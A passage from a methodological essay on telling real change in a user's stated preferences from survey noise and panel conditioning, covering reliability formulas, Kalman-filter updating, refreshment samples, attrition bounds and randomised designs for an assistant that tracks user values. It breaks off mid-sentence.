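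The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This happened for 17.5 per cent of the 470 events that had complete ratings and had already happened or were under way (95 per cent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9). The upper limit of five matches how their simulator works, but it means an event after which all six ratings moved that much counts as no change. The ratings that crossed the threshold moved by 3.64 points on average. The researchers then gave each life event in the simulator a 15 per cent chance of changing the user's preferences.

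That step treats all of the 17.5 per cent as real change, but noise alone would sometimes meet the same criterion. To estimate how often, assume that nobody's preferences change and that every rating has an independent, normally distributed error of the same size. Assume also that people round to whole points and that the ends of the scale don't get in the way. With an error of 1 point, the chance p that a single rating moves by three points or more is 8.3 per cent. The chance that between two and five of six ratings do so is

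1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p(1 − p)⁵ − p⁶

which comes to about 8 per cent. With an error of 1.3 points, p rises to 17.9 per cent and the result to about 29 per cent. (Treating ratings as continuous, with a cut-off of 2.5 points, gives 7 and 28 per cent.) An error of about 1.15 points would reproduce the whole 17.5 per cent without a single real change.

The average move of 3.64 points doesn't rule out noise either. Any set of moves chosen for being at least three points will average more than three, and noise alone would produce an average of 3.2 to 3.4.

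Li, Paranjape and colleagues also report how many events qualify under other cut-offs, which gives a better test. The noise columns below use the same assumptions as before.

| Minimum move in two to five ratings | Observed | Noise alone, error of 1 point | Noise alone, error of 1.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 84% | 76% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 58% | 79% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 8% | 29% |
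| 4 points | 6.6% | 0.3% | 5% |

Neither column matches the participants' answers, which included fewer small moves and more very large ones than the noise model predicts. An error of about 0.9 points would be small enough to match the two-point row, but it would produce only about 4 per cent in the three-point row. Allowing for the ends of the scale would make the very large moves even harder to explain, because a rating already near 7 has little room to rise.

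So equal noise in everybody does not fully explain this pattern. Some of the events may have changed people's preferences, but a minority of erratic participants could also produce the pattern. Someone who picked every rating at random would meet the three-point criterion 77 per cent of the time, so if a little over a fifth of participants did this, they would account for the full 17.5 per cent. The surveys included attention checks, which makes so many random answers unlikely, but a larger number of careless participants would have a similar effect. The kidney study found that some people's answers were much steadier than others', so this possibility is worth checking, for example by seeing whether the same few participants account for most of the qualifying events.

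### The missing comparison group

The study already provides a direct way to measure the baseline, because some planned events were delayed or cancelled and the people who had planned them still rated the same kind of preferences twice, two weeks apart. If large moves also followed 15 per cent of cancelled events, the events themselves would explain only about 2.5 of the 17.5 points, whereas if the figure were 3 per cent, most of the change would be real.

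The researchers left delayed and cancelled events out of their main estimate, and the paper gives no separate result for them. The released data list the status of all 960 planned events alongside the ratings, so others can make the comparison.

Comparing people whose planned event took place with people whose event was cancelled would reduce random error. It would also largely remove effects of the questioning that don't depend on the event, because both groups answered the same surveys equally often. But a cancelled holiday can itself change how someone feels about travel, and people whose plans fall through may lead less settled lives. People whose event was delayed are probably a better comparison, because the experience is still to come.

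As another check, a researcher could repeatedly draw six of the 52 regular ratings at random for each participant and count how often two to five of them moved by three points. People chose the six event-related preferences because they expected the event to affect them, so those might move more for that reason alone.

The participants also weren't typical users. All but one were under 40, and about 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training. People who rate things for a living may give steadier or more mechanical ratings than most people.

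In the first survey, the study also asked participants to predict how they would rate each of the 52 preferences at all six later dates, a total of 312 forecasts. A forecast can influence the rating it is meant to predict, much as asking people whether they will vote can affect whether they do. From the third survey on, participants could explain any rating that was at least two points away from an earlier forecast. If they found this tedious, they had a reason to keep their ratings close to their forecasts, which would make the data understate change wherever they had predicted none. Asking only a random half of the participants for forecasts would show how much forecasting affected the ratings.

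## Telling a lasting change from a passing one

Repeating a question after three weeks shows how much our user's answers vary when her values have had little time to change. Six months is long enough for her values to change, so her rise from 4 to 6 could be a real shift, passing variation, or some of each. A third answer helps because passing variation goes away. If she gives a 4 in August, her 6 in July probably reflected a good week. Another 6 would make a real shift more likely, though the third answer contains error too.

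### Why researchers need three waves

Suppose many people answer the career question at two dates, and their answers correlate at 0.6. The correlation could be below 1 because of low reliability or low *stability*, the correlation between people's true values at the two dates. The answers may be perfectly reliable and people may have changed a good deal relative to one another, or nobody may have changed and 40 per cent of the variation may be passing. Rudinger and Rietz (1993) use the same figure to make this point in *Und mal wieder*.

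In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how a third wave can separate the two. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, apply his model to the General Social Survey. If r12 is the correlation between waves 1 and 2, and so on, then

r12 = reliability × stability from wave 1 to 2

r23 = reliability × stability from wave 2 to 3

r13 = reliability × stability from wave 1 to 2 × stability from wave 2 to 3

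Error weakens all three correlations equally, but change accumulates, so it weakens r13 the most. Solving the equations gives

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

stability from wave 1 to 2 = r13 / r23

If answers correlate at 0.6 between waves 1 and 2, 0.6 between waves 2 and 3, and 0.5 between waves 1 and 3, reliability is 0.36 / 0.5 = 0.72 and stability is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, so people have changed somewhat. If all three correlations are 0.6, reliability is 0.6 and stability is 1, so all the change in their answers is passing.

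These two conclusions differ a lot, even though only one correlation changed, and by only 0.1. With 400 people, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.07 either way, so one survey could easily have produced either result. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that such estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when stability is low.

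The formulas also rest on assumptions, which Cernat, Lugtig and colleagues (2014) set out in *Assessing and relaxing assumptions in quasi-simplex models*. The three that matter most here are that errors at different waves are unrelated, that reliability stays the same, and that wave 1 affects wave 3 only through wave 2. A temporary setback breaks the third assumption. Hout and Hastings suspect that during the 2008 recession, people who had lost a job since 2006 were more likely to be working by 2010 than people who had no job in 2006.

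The method failed badly on one of their questions, which asked Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010 how much confidence they had in the people running the executive branch. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush in 2009, so the first and last answers were almost uncorrelated. The method divides by that correlation, and dividing by a number so close to zero gave a reliability of 10, when the maximum is 1.

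Cernat and colleagues tested the assumptions on five waves of the British Household Panel Survey and found that most held. In 4 of the 22 cases they analysed, relaxing an assumption changed the conclusions. Long (2025) argues in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use* that the model's assumptions may make media habits look more stable than they are.

### How reliable survey answers are

Hout and Hastings estimated the reliability of 265 core questions in the General Social Survey, using answers from people interviewed three times at two-year intervals. As a check, they included facts that can't change, such as month of birth, and the stability estimates for these were close to 1, as they should be.

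| Kind of question | Median reliability | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as education or religious denomination | 0.92 | 88 |
| All beliefs and values | 0.71 | 97 |
| Beliefs about sex and sexuality | 0.84 | 16 |
| Religious beliefs | 0.81 | 12 |
| Beliefs about gender and family | 0.62 | 12 |
| Beliefs about race | 0.49 | 16 |
| Ratings of oneself and one's situation, such as job satisfaction | 0.68 | 22 |
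| Attitudes to institutions, public spending and other issues | 0.66 | 63 |

The low figure for race may be partly due to a failure of the method. Hout and Hastings think Obama's candidacy may have changed what some of the questions meant to people.

An assistant needs the error of a single answer, which its builder can calculate from these figures. Suppose users' career ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 points and a reliability of 0.7, which is typical of questions about values. Passing variation then makes up 30 per cent of the variance of 3.24, or about 1.0. The typical error is the square root of that, about 1 point, which is large enough to cause the frequent false alarms described earlier.

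Reliability depends on how much people differ from each other as well as on how steady each person's answers are. If nearly everybody rates honesty a 6 or 7, the question will have low reliability even if each person's answer hardly changes. A builder who applies estimates from one group of users to another should therefore carry over the error variance rather than the reliability.

Correlations also don't detect a change that moves everybody by the same amount. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of Americans with hardly any confidence in the people running banks rose from 15 to 42 per cent. If everyone had lost the same amount of confidence, the stability estimate would have stayed at 1. Heise's formulas would also not show the change if a software update raised every user's rating by a point.

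### Do people update or return to where they were?

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two simple accounts of how a person answers the same question over time. In the *active updating model*, each answer starts from the previous one and shifts with whatever has happened since. In the *settled dispositions model*, answers vary around a fixed position. Good news about promotions might raise our user's rating under either model, but her next answer would start from that higher rating only under the active updating model.

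If people are settled, their answers at waves 1 and 2 are equally good guides to wave 3. If people update, wave 2 is the better guide. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predict the third answer from the other two:

predicted answer 3 = α + φβ × answer 2 + (1 − φ)β × answer 1

Here α is a constant, β measures how predictable people are overall, and φ is the share of the prediction that rests on the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 suggests that people have settled views, and a φ closer to 1 suggests that they are updating them. In the examples above, three correlations of 0.6 give a φ of 0.5, and correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 give a φ of about 0.68.

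They applied this to 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour that the General Social Survey asked in three waves between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the questions, about 40 per cent. Most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6, so even where some people had changed for good, most of the movement in answers was error or short-lived change.

Kiley and Vaisey use the example of whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave different answers at the first two waves. If all 257 had settled views and their answers had only wavered, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again at wave 3, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, showed lasting change.

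That figure is probably too low. If x people had really changed and kept their new answer, half of the remaining 257 − x would have repeated theirs by chance. Setting x + (257 − x) / 2 equal to 147 gives x = 37, or 1.6 per cent of the sample. Lasting change is still rare after doubling the estimate, because Kiley and Vaisey found it in less than 1 per cent of people on most questions and in no more than 5 per cent on any.

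All six questions on gay rights were exceptions, showing updating at a time when public debate on the subject was shifting fast. Changes in party membership, churchgoing and visits to bars also tended to last, perhaps because other people and institutions help to sustain them. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, only respondents aged 30 or under showed lasting change. Answers also showed lasting change when the thing being asked about had changed, as with confidence in the executive branch after a new president took office. A new senior post at our user's firm may have a similar effect, because "career advancement" now refers to a particular job she could get.

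Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the analysis in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, with a method that uses all three answers more fully. They counted each question in each panel as a separate case, for a total of 536. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of cases and the updating model in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars.

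A German study, *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture* (Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues, 2021), put 47 questions to about 400 people three times, two to three months apart. These intervals are closer to an assistant's. Answers to only four questions showed lasting change. But people had less time to change than in the American panel, and a sample of 400 would miss small effects.

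### What longer panels add

Four years may be too short to see adults change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, examined 428 questions from panels in five countries, some of which ran for decades. His model, which gives each person a starting position and a steady trend, was the best fit for 297 questions, while the settled model was best for 112 and the updating model for none. Lersch concludes that people change permanently over their lives, but that these changes are small compared with the differences between people, and that answers also fluctuate a lot from year to year.

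Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the two sides agree more than they seem to. Both asked whether people had changed at all on a given question, and with enough time and a large enough sample, the answer is nearly always yes. They put the average change in Lersch's data at only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. On our user's scale, where the standard deviation is 1.8 points, that is about an eighth of a point.

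Edelmann and colleagues then measured change in the answers to 609 questions from seven panels. They set aside passing variation and split the rest into stable differences between people and lasting change within them. Lasting change made up 9 per cent of this remaining variation for the median question and never more than 26 per cent. It was largest for questions about life satisfaction, personal finances and particular political leaders or parties. Passing variation typically accounted for 22 to 37 per cent of all variation in answers, several times as much as lasting change.

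Other recent studies had similar results. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found in two long German panels that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, presented in August 2026, reports that for several British questions, allowing for systematic change hardly improved predictions of people's answers.

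When a user's answer changes, the assistant should start by expecting it to change back. This expectation comes from surveys that questioned people regardless of whether anything had happened to them, so it should be weaker for a user who has just had a child or changed jobs.

### A version for one user

Heise's formulas use correlations across many people, so they can't be applied to our user alone. But a series of her answers contains similar information. Suppose her true value drifts a little between check-ins, by a random amount with variance q, and each answer adds a separate error with variance r. Then

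change in her answer = drift + new error − old error

The changes have a variance of q + 2r. Each error raises one change and lowers the next, so successive changes have a covariance of −r. The correlation between successive changes is −0.5 if every movement is passing, because a rise tends to be followed by a fall, and 0 if every movement lasts.

Suppose the variance of her changes is 2.4 and the covariance is −1.0. Then r = 1.0 and q = 2.4 − 2 × 1.0 = 0.4. The assistant can use these figures to decide how far to move its estimate after each answer. Let p be the variance of its uncertainty just before she answers. Once the assistant has had a few answers, p settles at

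p = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2 = (0.4 + √1.76) / 2 ≈ 0.86

share of the way to move = p / (p + r) = 0.86 / 1.86 ≈ 0.46

Engineers call this a Kalman filter. Each answer moves the assistant's estimate 46 per cent of the way towards that answer. If the estimate is 4 and the user answers 6, it rises to 4.9. A second 6 raises it to 5.4, and a third raises it to 5.7. If she instead answers 4 after the first 6, the estimate falls to 4.5.

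The estimate therefore depends on the earlier answers as well as the latest one. If the assistant starts with an estimate of 4, six monthly answers of 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 6 bring it to 4.9, while answers of 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6 bring it to 5.9. Even after six answers, the estimate has a typical error of about 0.7 points, which the assistant should store with the estimate.

A q of 0.4 is high for most values if the user answers every three months. The same question has a variance of 3.24 and a reliability of 0.7, so the variance of true values is 0.7 × 3.24 ≈ 2.27. Few of the beliefs and values that Hout and Hastings studied had a stability below 0.8. If this one has a stability of 0.9 over two years, new drift over that period is 2.27 × (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.43, or about 0.05 per quarter. With a q of 0.05, the assistant should move only 20 per cent of the way to each new answer. If the user mentions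 a major event, such as the new post, the builder could raise q to 1 for the next answer only, and the assistant would then move about 55 per cent of the way.

A model of gradual drift fits poorly when someone changes her mind in a day. After a sudden, lasting shift, an assistant that moves its estimate 46 per cent of the way towards each new answer needs three answers to cover about 85 per cent of the distance, and one that moves 20 per cent needs nine. Raising q, the assumed amount of drift, after known events helps the estimate catch up faster, but it doesn't help with shifts that the user never mentions.

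### How many answers it takes

One user will almost never give enough answers to estimate her own q. With the figures above and 25 answers, the standard error of q is about 0.7, which is larger than q, and the formula would give an impossible negative value more than a quarter of the time. It takes roughly 300 answers before q is twice its standard error. Maximum likelihood, which uses the whole pattern of answers and not just neighbouring changes, cuts this to about 60. Collecting 60 answers would take five years of monthly questions or fifteen years of quarterly ones, and the six-month schedule suggested earlier gives only four.

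The company can instead estimate q and r for each question from thousands of users who have each answered it four or five times, and apply those figures to everybody. The shared figures can be wrong for a particular user without adding much error. Suppose our user's true q is 0.4 but the company's figure is 0.1, so the assistant moves 27 per cent of the way towards her latest answer instead of 46. Its typical error rises from 0.68 to 0.78 points. With a company figure of 1.0, the error would be 0.72. Believing her latest answer outright would give an error of 1.0.

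If the company has already estimated r, it needs fewer answers to check whether one large step has lasted. The difference between the average of k answers before the step and k answers after it has a standard error of √(2r / k). When r is 1, a two-point rise is twice its standard error with two answers on each side and nearly three times with four. But a builder who searches a record for the largest step will fairly often find one that arose by chance, so the comparison works best when a known event fixes the date of the step.

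Even with long records of people's answers, it is hard to tell which individuals really changed. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, simulated surveys in which they knew who had really changed, then tried to pick those people out from their yes-or-no answers. They found 43 and 36 per cent of them in simulations of two three-wave surveys, and 61 per cent in a simulation based on 213 people who answered 17 times over 34 weeks. All three figures are for a researcher who already knows how many people changed. Seven-point ratings carry more information than yes-or-no answers, so an assistant might do better, but nobody seems to have tested this.

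The same study explains why the company's totals can't show how any one user changed. Support for legalising marijuana rose in the General Social Survey, and the panel answers were consistent with either a small shift in many people or a large shift in a few. An assistant that assumed every user had shifted by the average amount would be slightly wrong about everybody in the first case and badly wrong about the few who changed in the second.

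### How panel conditioning misleads these methods

If repeated asking makes people's answers steadier, error shrinks over time, which breaks the assumption of equal reliability. If people remember their earlier answers, their errors are no longer independent. The table applies Heise's formulas to invented examples of both problems.

| What really happens | r12, r23, r13 | Estimated reliability | Estimated stability, waves 1 to 2 | Estimated stability, waves 2 to 3 |
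|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes and error stays the same | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nobody changes, but reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.59, 0.75, 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| Nobody changes, but people partly repeat their most recent answer | 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| People change, but stick to their first answer to seem consistent | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

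When answers become steadier, people appear to have changed between the first two waves even though nobody did. The error shows up as an estimate of later stability above 1, which is an impossible value. Kiley and Vaisey's method has the same weakness. In this example φ would be 0.70, higher than for most of their questions, only because the second answer contains less error than the first. They acknowledge that people whose opinions firm up because of the survey would look like updaters.

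People's memory of their earlier answers can make stability look too low or too high. Cernat and colleagues warn that if people remember only their latest answer, answers in neighbouring waves match too closely, so reliability looks too high and stability too low. If people instead repeat their first answer throughout, the record misses real change and their values look stable. The last row of the table therefore looks like the first row would with a more reliable question.

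The one-user method has the same problem. Suppose our user's true value never moves, the error variance is 1.0, and half the time she repeats her previous answer from memory. The changes between her answers will have a variance of 1.0, and consecutive changes will have a covariance of −0.25. The formulas then give an r of 0.25 and a q of 0.5, so the assistant would move 73 per cent of the way to each new answer. It would be responding only to error, which looks like real change because each chance error lasts until she next thinks about the question. A bad mood that lasts through several check-ins has much the same effect.

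If the model is right, changes two steps apart should be unrelated. In this example their covariance is −0.125, but one user's record is too short to test the model. The company could use pooled data for a partial check. It could also compare q at short and long intervals, since real drift should grow with time and the memory of earlier answers should fade.

If asking only makes her answers steadier, the harm is smaller. Suppose r falls from 1.0 to 0.5 as she gets used to the question, while q stays at 0.4. Her values are still drifting as much as before, but the variance of the changes in her answers drops from 2.4 to 1.4, so a builder might conclude that her values had settled. The assistant should now move 58 per cent of the way to each new answer, and if it still moves only 46 per cent, it will follow real changes too slowly.

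### Detected, but not explained

All these methods detect lasting changes in answers, which may not be lasting changes in values. If our user keeps giving a 6 because it brings job leads, the estimate will settle near 6 even though her values haven't changed. Kiley and Vaisey count a change as updating even if the survey caused it, because the source doesn't matter for their question. The source does matter for an assistant, but an estimate that has stayed near 6 for a year could have come from a new post at her firm, a year of being asked about her career, or a year of reading the courses the assistant suggested.

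## Finding out what caused a lasting change

Suppose an assistant asks a user the career question on the first of every month, and her rating rises by half a point each time. Leaving aside anything the assistant recommends to her, let a be the outside change in one month and b the amount that each question adds. Then

a + b = 0.5

The rise could be entirely outside change (a = 0.5, b = 0), entirely measurement-induced drift (a = 0, b = 0.5), or a mix of the two, such as a = 0.3 and b = 0.2. It is also possible that a is −0.2 and b is 0.7, which would mean that she is losing interest in promotion while the questions raise her ratings. Waiting longer doesn't help, because each extra month also brings one more question. The ambiguity would remain even if her ratings contained no error.

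### Users who joined at different dates

On the same day, some users have answered the career question twelve times and others only three, depending on the month they joined. Comparing these users only partly separates the effect of time from the effect of repeated questions, as the sociologist Shoki Okubo proves in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (September 2026).

Okubo treats the average answer of each group of people as a sum:

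average answer = effect of the date + effect of the joining date + effect of tenure

With monthly questions, a person who joined in month e has answered t − e earlier questions by month t. Now pick any number m and make three changes at once. Add m × (t − e) to the effect of tenure, subtract m × t from the effect of the date, and add m × e to the effect of the joining date. The changes cancel:

m(t − e) − mt + me = 0

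Every average stays exactly where it was, whatever m is. So no quantity of such data can reveal a straight-line trend in panel conditioning.

Suppose that in July users rate their careers 0.1 points higher for every extra month they have spent with the assistant. The questions may have raised their ratings by 0.1 a month, or people who signed up earlier may have been more ambitious from the start, as early customers of a new product might well be. The company could compare the first ratings given by each month's recruits. But if those are the same every month, recruits may all have been alike, or each month's recruits may have been a little less ambitious than the last while interest in careers rose among everybody.

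The three paths below would all produce the same averages because they differ only by a straight line. Their departures from a straight line are therefore the same.

| Effect on the rating at the | 1st question | 2nd question | 3rd question | 4th question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking stops mattering after the third question | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Asking keeps raising the rating | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
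| Asking raises the rating, then lowers it | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In every row, the step from one question to the next shrinks by 0.4 and then by 0.2. The company could establish that the effect of asking slows down, but not that it stops. Survey researchers often say that conditioning happens in the first few waves, but data of this kind can show only that it slows after those waves.

Researchers can detect even the slowing only if people join at intervals of one wave, or at mixed intervals with no common divisor greater than one, and the survey follows the later joiners for long enough. If a panel recruits every four waves, researchers can estimate the shape of the effect only in steps of four. An assistant that gains users every day easily meets the condition on joining intervals. It is harder to ensure that the three effects simply add together, so that a fifth question has the same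 effect on January's recruits as on June's. A product redesign in April could make that effect differ between the two groups.

Estimating the straight line requires an assumption. A researcher could assume that asking has no further effect after, say, the fifth question. This fixes m, but the same data can't test the assumption, because they would fit a steadily growing effect as well as a flat one. A researcher could instead assume a limit on how much successive groups of recruits differ. If recruits from neighbouring months differ by at most 0.02 points, the company knows the effect of six extra questions to within 0.12 points either way.

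### What uneven spacing adds

The number of questions a user has answered grows in proportion to time only if the questions are evenly spaced. In the six-month schedule suggested earlier, the gaps are unequal because our user rates her career in weeks 1, 4, 14 and 26. If her rating rises from 4 to 6 over that time, a steady outside change would produce different ratings in weeks 4 and 14 than a steady effect of each question would.

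| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 14 | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same rise every week | 4 | 4.24 | 5.04 | 6 |
| The same rise with every question | 4 | 4.67 | 5.33 | 6 |

The predictions always differ by less than half a point, while a single answer has a typical error of about 1 point. Fitting both effects to these four answers would give the effect per question a standard error of about 1.9 points, nearly three times the supposed effect of 0.67 points. Even this assumes that outside change is steady, which it often isn't. If her firm announced the senior post in week 3, her rating would jump in week 4, just as if the question had caused it. Without some assumption about how outside change varies over time, one person's record can't separate the two effects, however irregular the schedule.

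Uneven spacing is more useful with many people. The Current Population Survey, the American survey behind the unemployment rate, interviews a household for four months, leaves it alone for eight, and returns for four more. Nine months pass between the fourth and fifth interviews. If conditioning adds a fixed amount c at every interview, it adds only c across that gap. If it adds a fixed amount every month, it adds nine times the monthly amount. So the quantity

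(step from 4th to 5th interview) − 9 × (step from 1st to 2nd interview)

equals −8c in one case and 0 in the other. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* shows that a survey can estimate this quantity if it has at least ten groups that joined in successive months, and estimates their differences jointly. With two to nine groups it cannot tell a fixed effect per interview from no effect. An effect that grows steadily with the time since the first interview, as might happen if one question sets a person thinking for a year, looks like no effect at all even with ten groups.

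An assistant could copy this by giving randomly chosen users long breaks from questions about a topic. The random intervals of 10 to 16 weeks in the earlier schedule help a little, but if two users joined on the same day, the number of questions they have answered a year later will differ by only one or two. A company that wants to measure the effect of asking needs a larger difference.

### Comparing experienced people with new ones

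Refreshment samples control for joining date by design. If a survey draws newcomers at random from the same population as its existing members, and asks them the same questions in the same way, joining date should have no effect of its own.

*A Test Based on Panel Refreshments for Panel Conditioning* (Van Landeghem, 2014) examines why life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, drops sharply during members' first years in the German Socio-Economic Panel. When this panel and a similar Swiss one recruited new samples, the newcomers were more satisfied than the experienced members, by 0.18 points in Switzerland in 2004 and by as much as 0.74 in East Germany in 2006. These gaps are adjusted for age, education, employment and marital status. Van Landeghem concludes that repeated interviewing, rather than a decline in how society was doing, can account for the trend.

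In West Germany, the gap also built up slowly. People at their first interview scored 0.49 points higher than people who had done at least six. The difference was 0.38 at the second interview, 0.29 at the third, 0.21 at the fourth and 0.18 at the fifth. Less than a quarter of the fall came between the first two interviews, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the first interview causes most of the change. In Switzerland, over half of the fall came between the first two interviews. These estimates don't separate out the effect of the year people joined, so they depend on samples from different years having started out alike.

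A question about life satisfaction is more like our user's career rating than most questions on which researchers have found conditioning, and asking it every year in a panel is similar to an assistant repeatedly bringing up the same value. But the panel comparison can't show whether being interviewed made people less satisfied or only changed how they reported their satisfaction.

To build a proper comparison group, the company can randomly choose some of January's users and wait until July to ask them the career question. They will have joined at the same time as the users it has asked every month, and in July both groups will answer on the same date, using the same version of the software. New users would be a worse comparison because they are not a random sample of the people who signed up in January.

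### When people leave

By July some users will have left, and those who stayed may have differed from them all along. Das, Toepoel and van Soest (2011), in *Nonparametric tests of panel conditioning and attrition bias in panel surveys*, calculated how much this can distort a comparison with newcomers if nothing is known about why people leave.

An example from the working paper by Das and colleagues shows the method. In 2003 they asked 1,510 members of a Dutch panel whether they knew what campylobacter was (a bacterium that causes food poisoning), and 19.3 per cent said yes. Two years later 28.1 per cent of the remaining members said yes, compared with 21.9 per cent of people asked for the first time. The 6.2-point gap could come from conditioning, attrition or both, because 18.8 per cent of the original members had left.

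If none of the people who dropped out would have said yes when asked again, the share for the whole original sample would be 0.812 × 28.1 = 22.8 per cent, and asking would have raised it by only 0.9 points. If all of them would have said yes, the effect would be 19.7 points. This range is as wide as the attrition rate, and once Das and colleagues allowed for sampling error, they could not rule out zero.

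They got a more informative result from a question about whether people had heard of a Dutch foundation that provides information on pensions. Only 10.7 per cent had left, so the effect was between 3.4 and 14.2 points, which is above zero even in the worst case. Under each of several milder assumptions about the people who left, the campylobacter effect was about 6 points. In the published article, such estimates agreed in most examples, but not all.

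For ratings, Okubo (2026), in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, uses a different calculation to bound the average effect on the people who stayed. The newcomers' ratings show what the full distribution looks like. If 80 per cent of the original group stayed, they could at the extremes be its top 80 per cent or its bottom 80 per cent. With a bell-shaped distribution, these groups average 0.35 standard deviations above and below the overall mean, respectively, so the bounds on the effect are 0.70 standard deviations apart. If only 60 per cent stayed, the bounds are 1.29 standard deviations apart.

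If career ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the bounds would be 1.26 points wide at 80 per cent retention. If long-standing users then rated their careers half a point above comparable first-time answerers, the effect of the questions could be anywhere from lowering their ratings by 0.1 points to raising them by 1.1. For a consumer product that keeps 60 per cent of its users for six months, the bounds would be 2.3 points wide, too wide to be of much use. Okubo also proves that the stayers' earlier answers and the timing of departures can't narrow the bounds unless the researcher assumes a link between who leaves at one wave and what people would have answered at another.

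If we assume that asking shifts everyone's answers by the same amount, the range narrows a good deal for a finely graded measure. That assumption hardly works on a seven-point scale, because nobody can move up from 7. Okubo derives a test for such scales that holds whatever made people leave. If 80 per cent of users stayed and 40 per cent of those give a 6, then the stayers who give a 6 make up 32 per cent of the original group. If only 25 per cent of comparable first-time answerers give a 6, departures alone can't explain the 32 per cent, so something has changed the stayers' answers.

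A popular remedy is to keep only the newcomers who go on to stay in the panel. When Van Landeghem did this, the gaps in life satisfaction widened slightly, to between 0.22 and 0.76 points. Okubo shows that this remedy can introduce its own bias. Suppose people are more likely to come back if they are interviewed on a good day. The newcomers who stay are then partly selected for their mood on the day of the comparison, so they look too satisfied. Experienced members were selected the same way at earlier interviews, so their mood on the day of the comparison is ordinary. A company that compares only users who are still active at the end of the year would run the same risk.

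### Choosing at random whom to ask

Random assignment solves more of these problems than a refreshment sample does. The company could ask a randomly chosen half of its users about their careers every month and the other half only in January and July. Outside events, seasons and software updates affect both halves alike on average, so the difference between them in July is the effect of the extra questions. The German and Pew experiments used this design with questions about the pandemic and the news.

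Suppose six-month changes in users' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The company then needs about 220 users in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.4 points, which is a very small experiment for a product with millions of users.

The lottery doesn't protect against differences in who drops out. In a review of existing designs, Okubo notes that equal dropout rates in the two groups don't by themselves make the remaining people comparable. Monthly questions might drive busy users out of one group, while a lack of attention drives the same number of lonely users out of the other.

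Another mistake is to vary something else along with the questions. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, a plan for developing guidance on medical trials, warns that digital health studies often build the measuring into the treatment, so that one group answers more questions than the other. Suppose a company tests a new career coach against no coach, and the coach asks users every week how ambitious they feel. The company would find it hard to tell whether the coaching or the weekly question had caused any change. The same plan also describes the reverse problem. Pedometers encourage people to walk, so a trial that gives them to both groups to count steps will underestimate the effect of a programme that relies on people monitoring their own activity.

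The *Solomon four-group design* randomly assigns people to receive the treatment or not and, separately, to answer questions beforehand or not. McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011) reviewed ten studies with this design in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* In one of them, a Norwegian trial, Kvalem and co-workers trained school students to teach their peers about sex. Six months later, the researchers asked participants who had been sexually active before the trial whether they had used a condom the last time they had sex.

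| | Questionnaire beforehand | No questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% (51 of 73) | 43% (21 of 49) |
| No training | 51% (76 of 148) | 52% (69 of 133) |

An ordinary trial would have given everyone the questionnaire and found that training raised condom use by 19 points. Among students who had not filled it in, condom use was 9 points lower with training than without it. The questionnaire made almost no difference by itself (51 against 52 per cent), but a large one when combined with training. Kvalem and co-workers suggest that the questionnaire prompted students to reflect on their own behaviour.

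This is weak evidence for a general rule. Only 49 students had the training without the questionnaire, the groups seem to have lost members at different rates, and the differences were no longer significant after twelve months. None of the other nine studies reported such a combined effect on behaviour. McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there were too few good studies to say whether questionnaires bias trials.

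For an assistant, the treatment could be its course suggestions, and comparing the four groups would show whether the career question makes users more open to them. Detecting a combined effect takes about four times as many people as detecting a simple effect of the same size. *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health* describes a trial of app-supported exercise that used this design with 107 university students in groups of 25 to 29. By the usual formula, groups of that size give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a combined effect only if it is larger than one standard deviation.

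### Why an average leaves one user's case open

Suppose the company runs its experiment and finds that six months of questions raise career ratings by 0.4 points on average. Our user's rating rose by 2 points. If the questions affect everyone equally, they explain a fifth of her rise. If they raise the ratings of one user in five by 2 points and don't affect the rest, they explain either all of her rise or none of it, depending on whether she is one of the affected users.

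Counting users gives a little more. Say that 30 per cent of the users whom the assistant asked every month rose by 2 points or more, compared with 20 per cent of those it asked only twice. If asking never prevents such a rise, then

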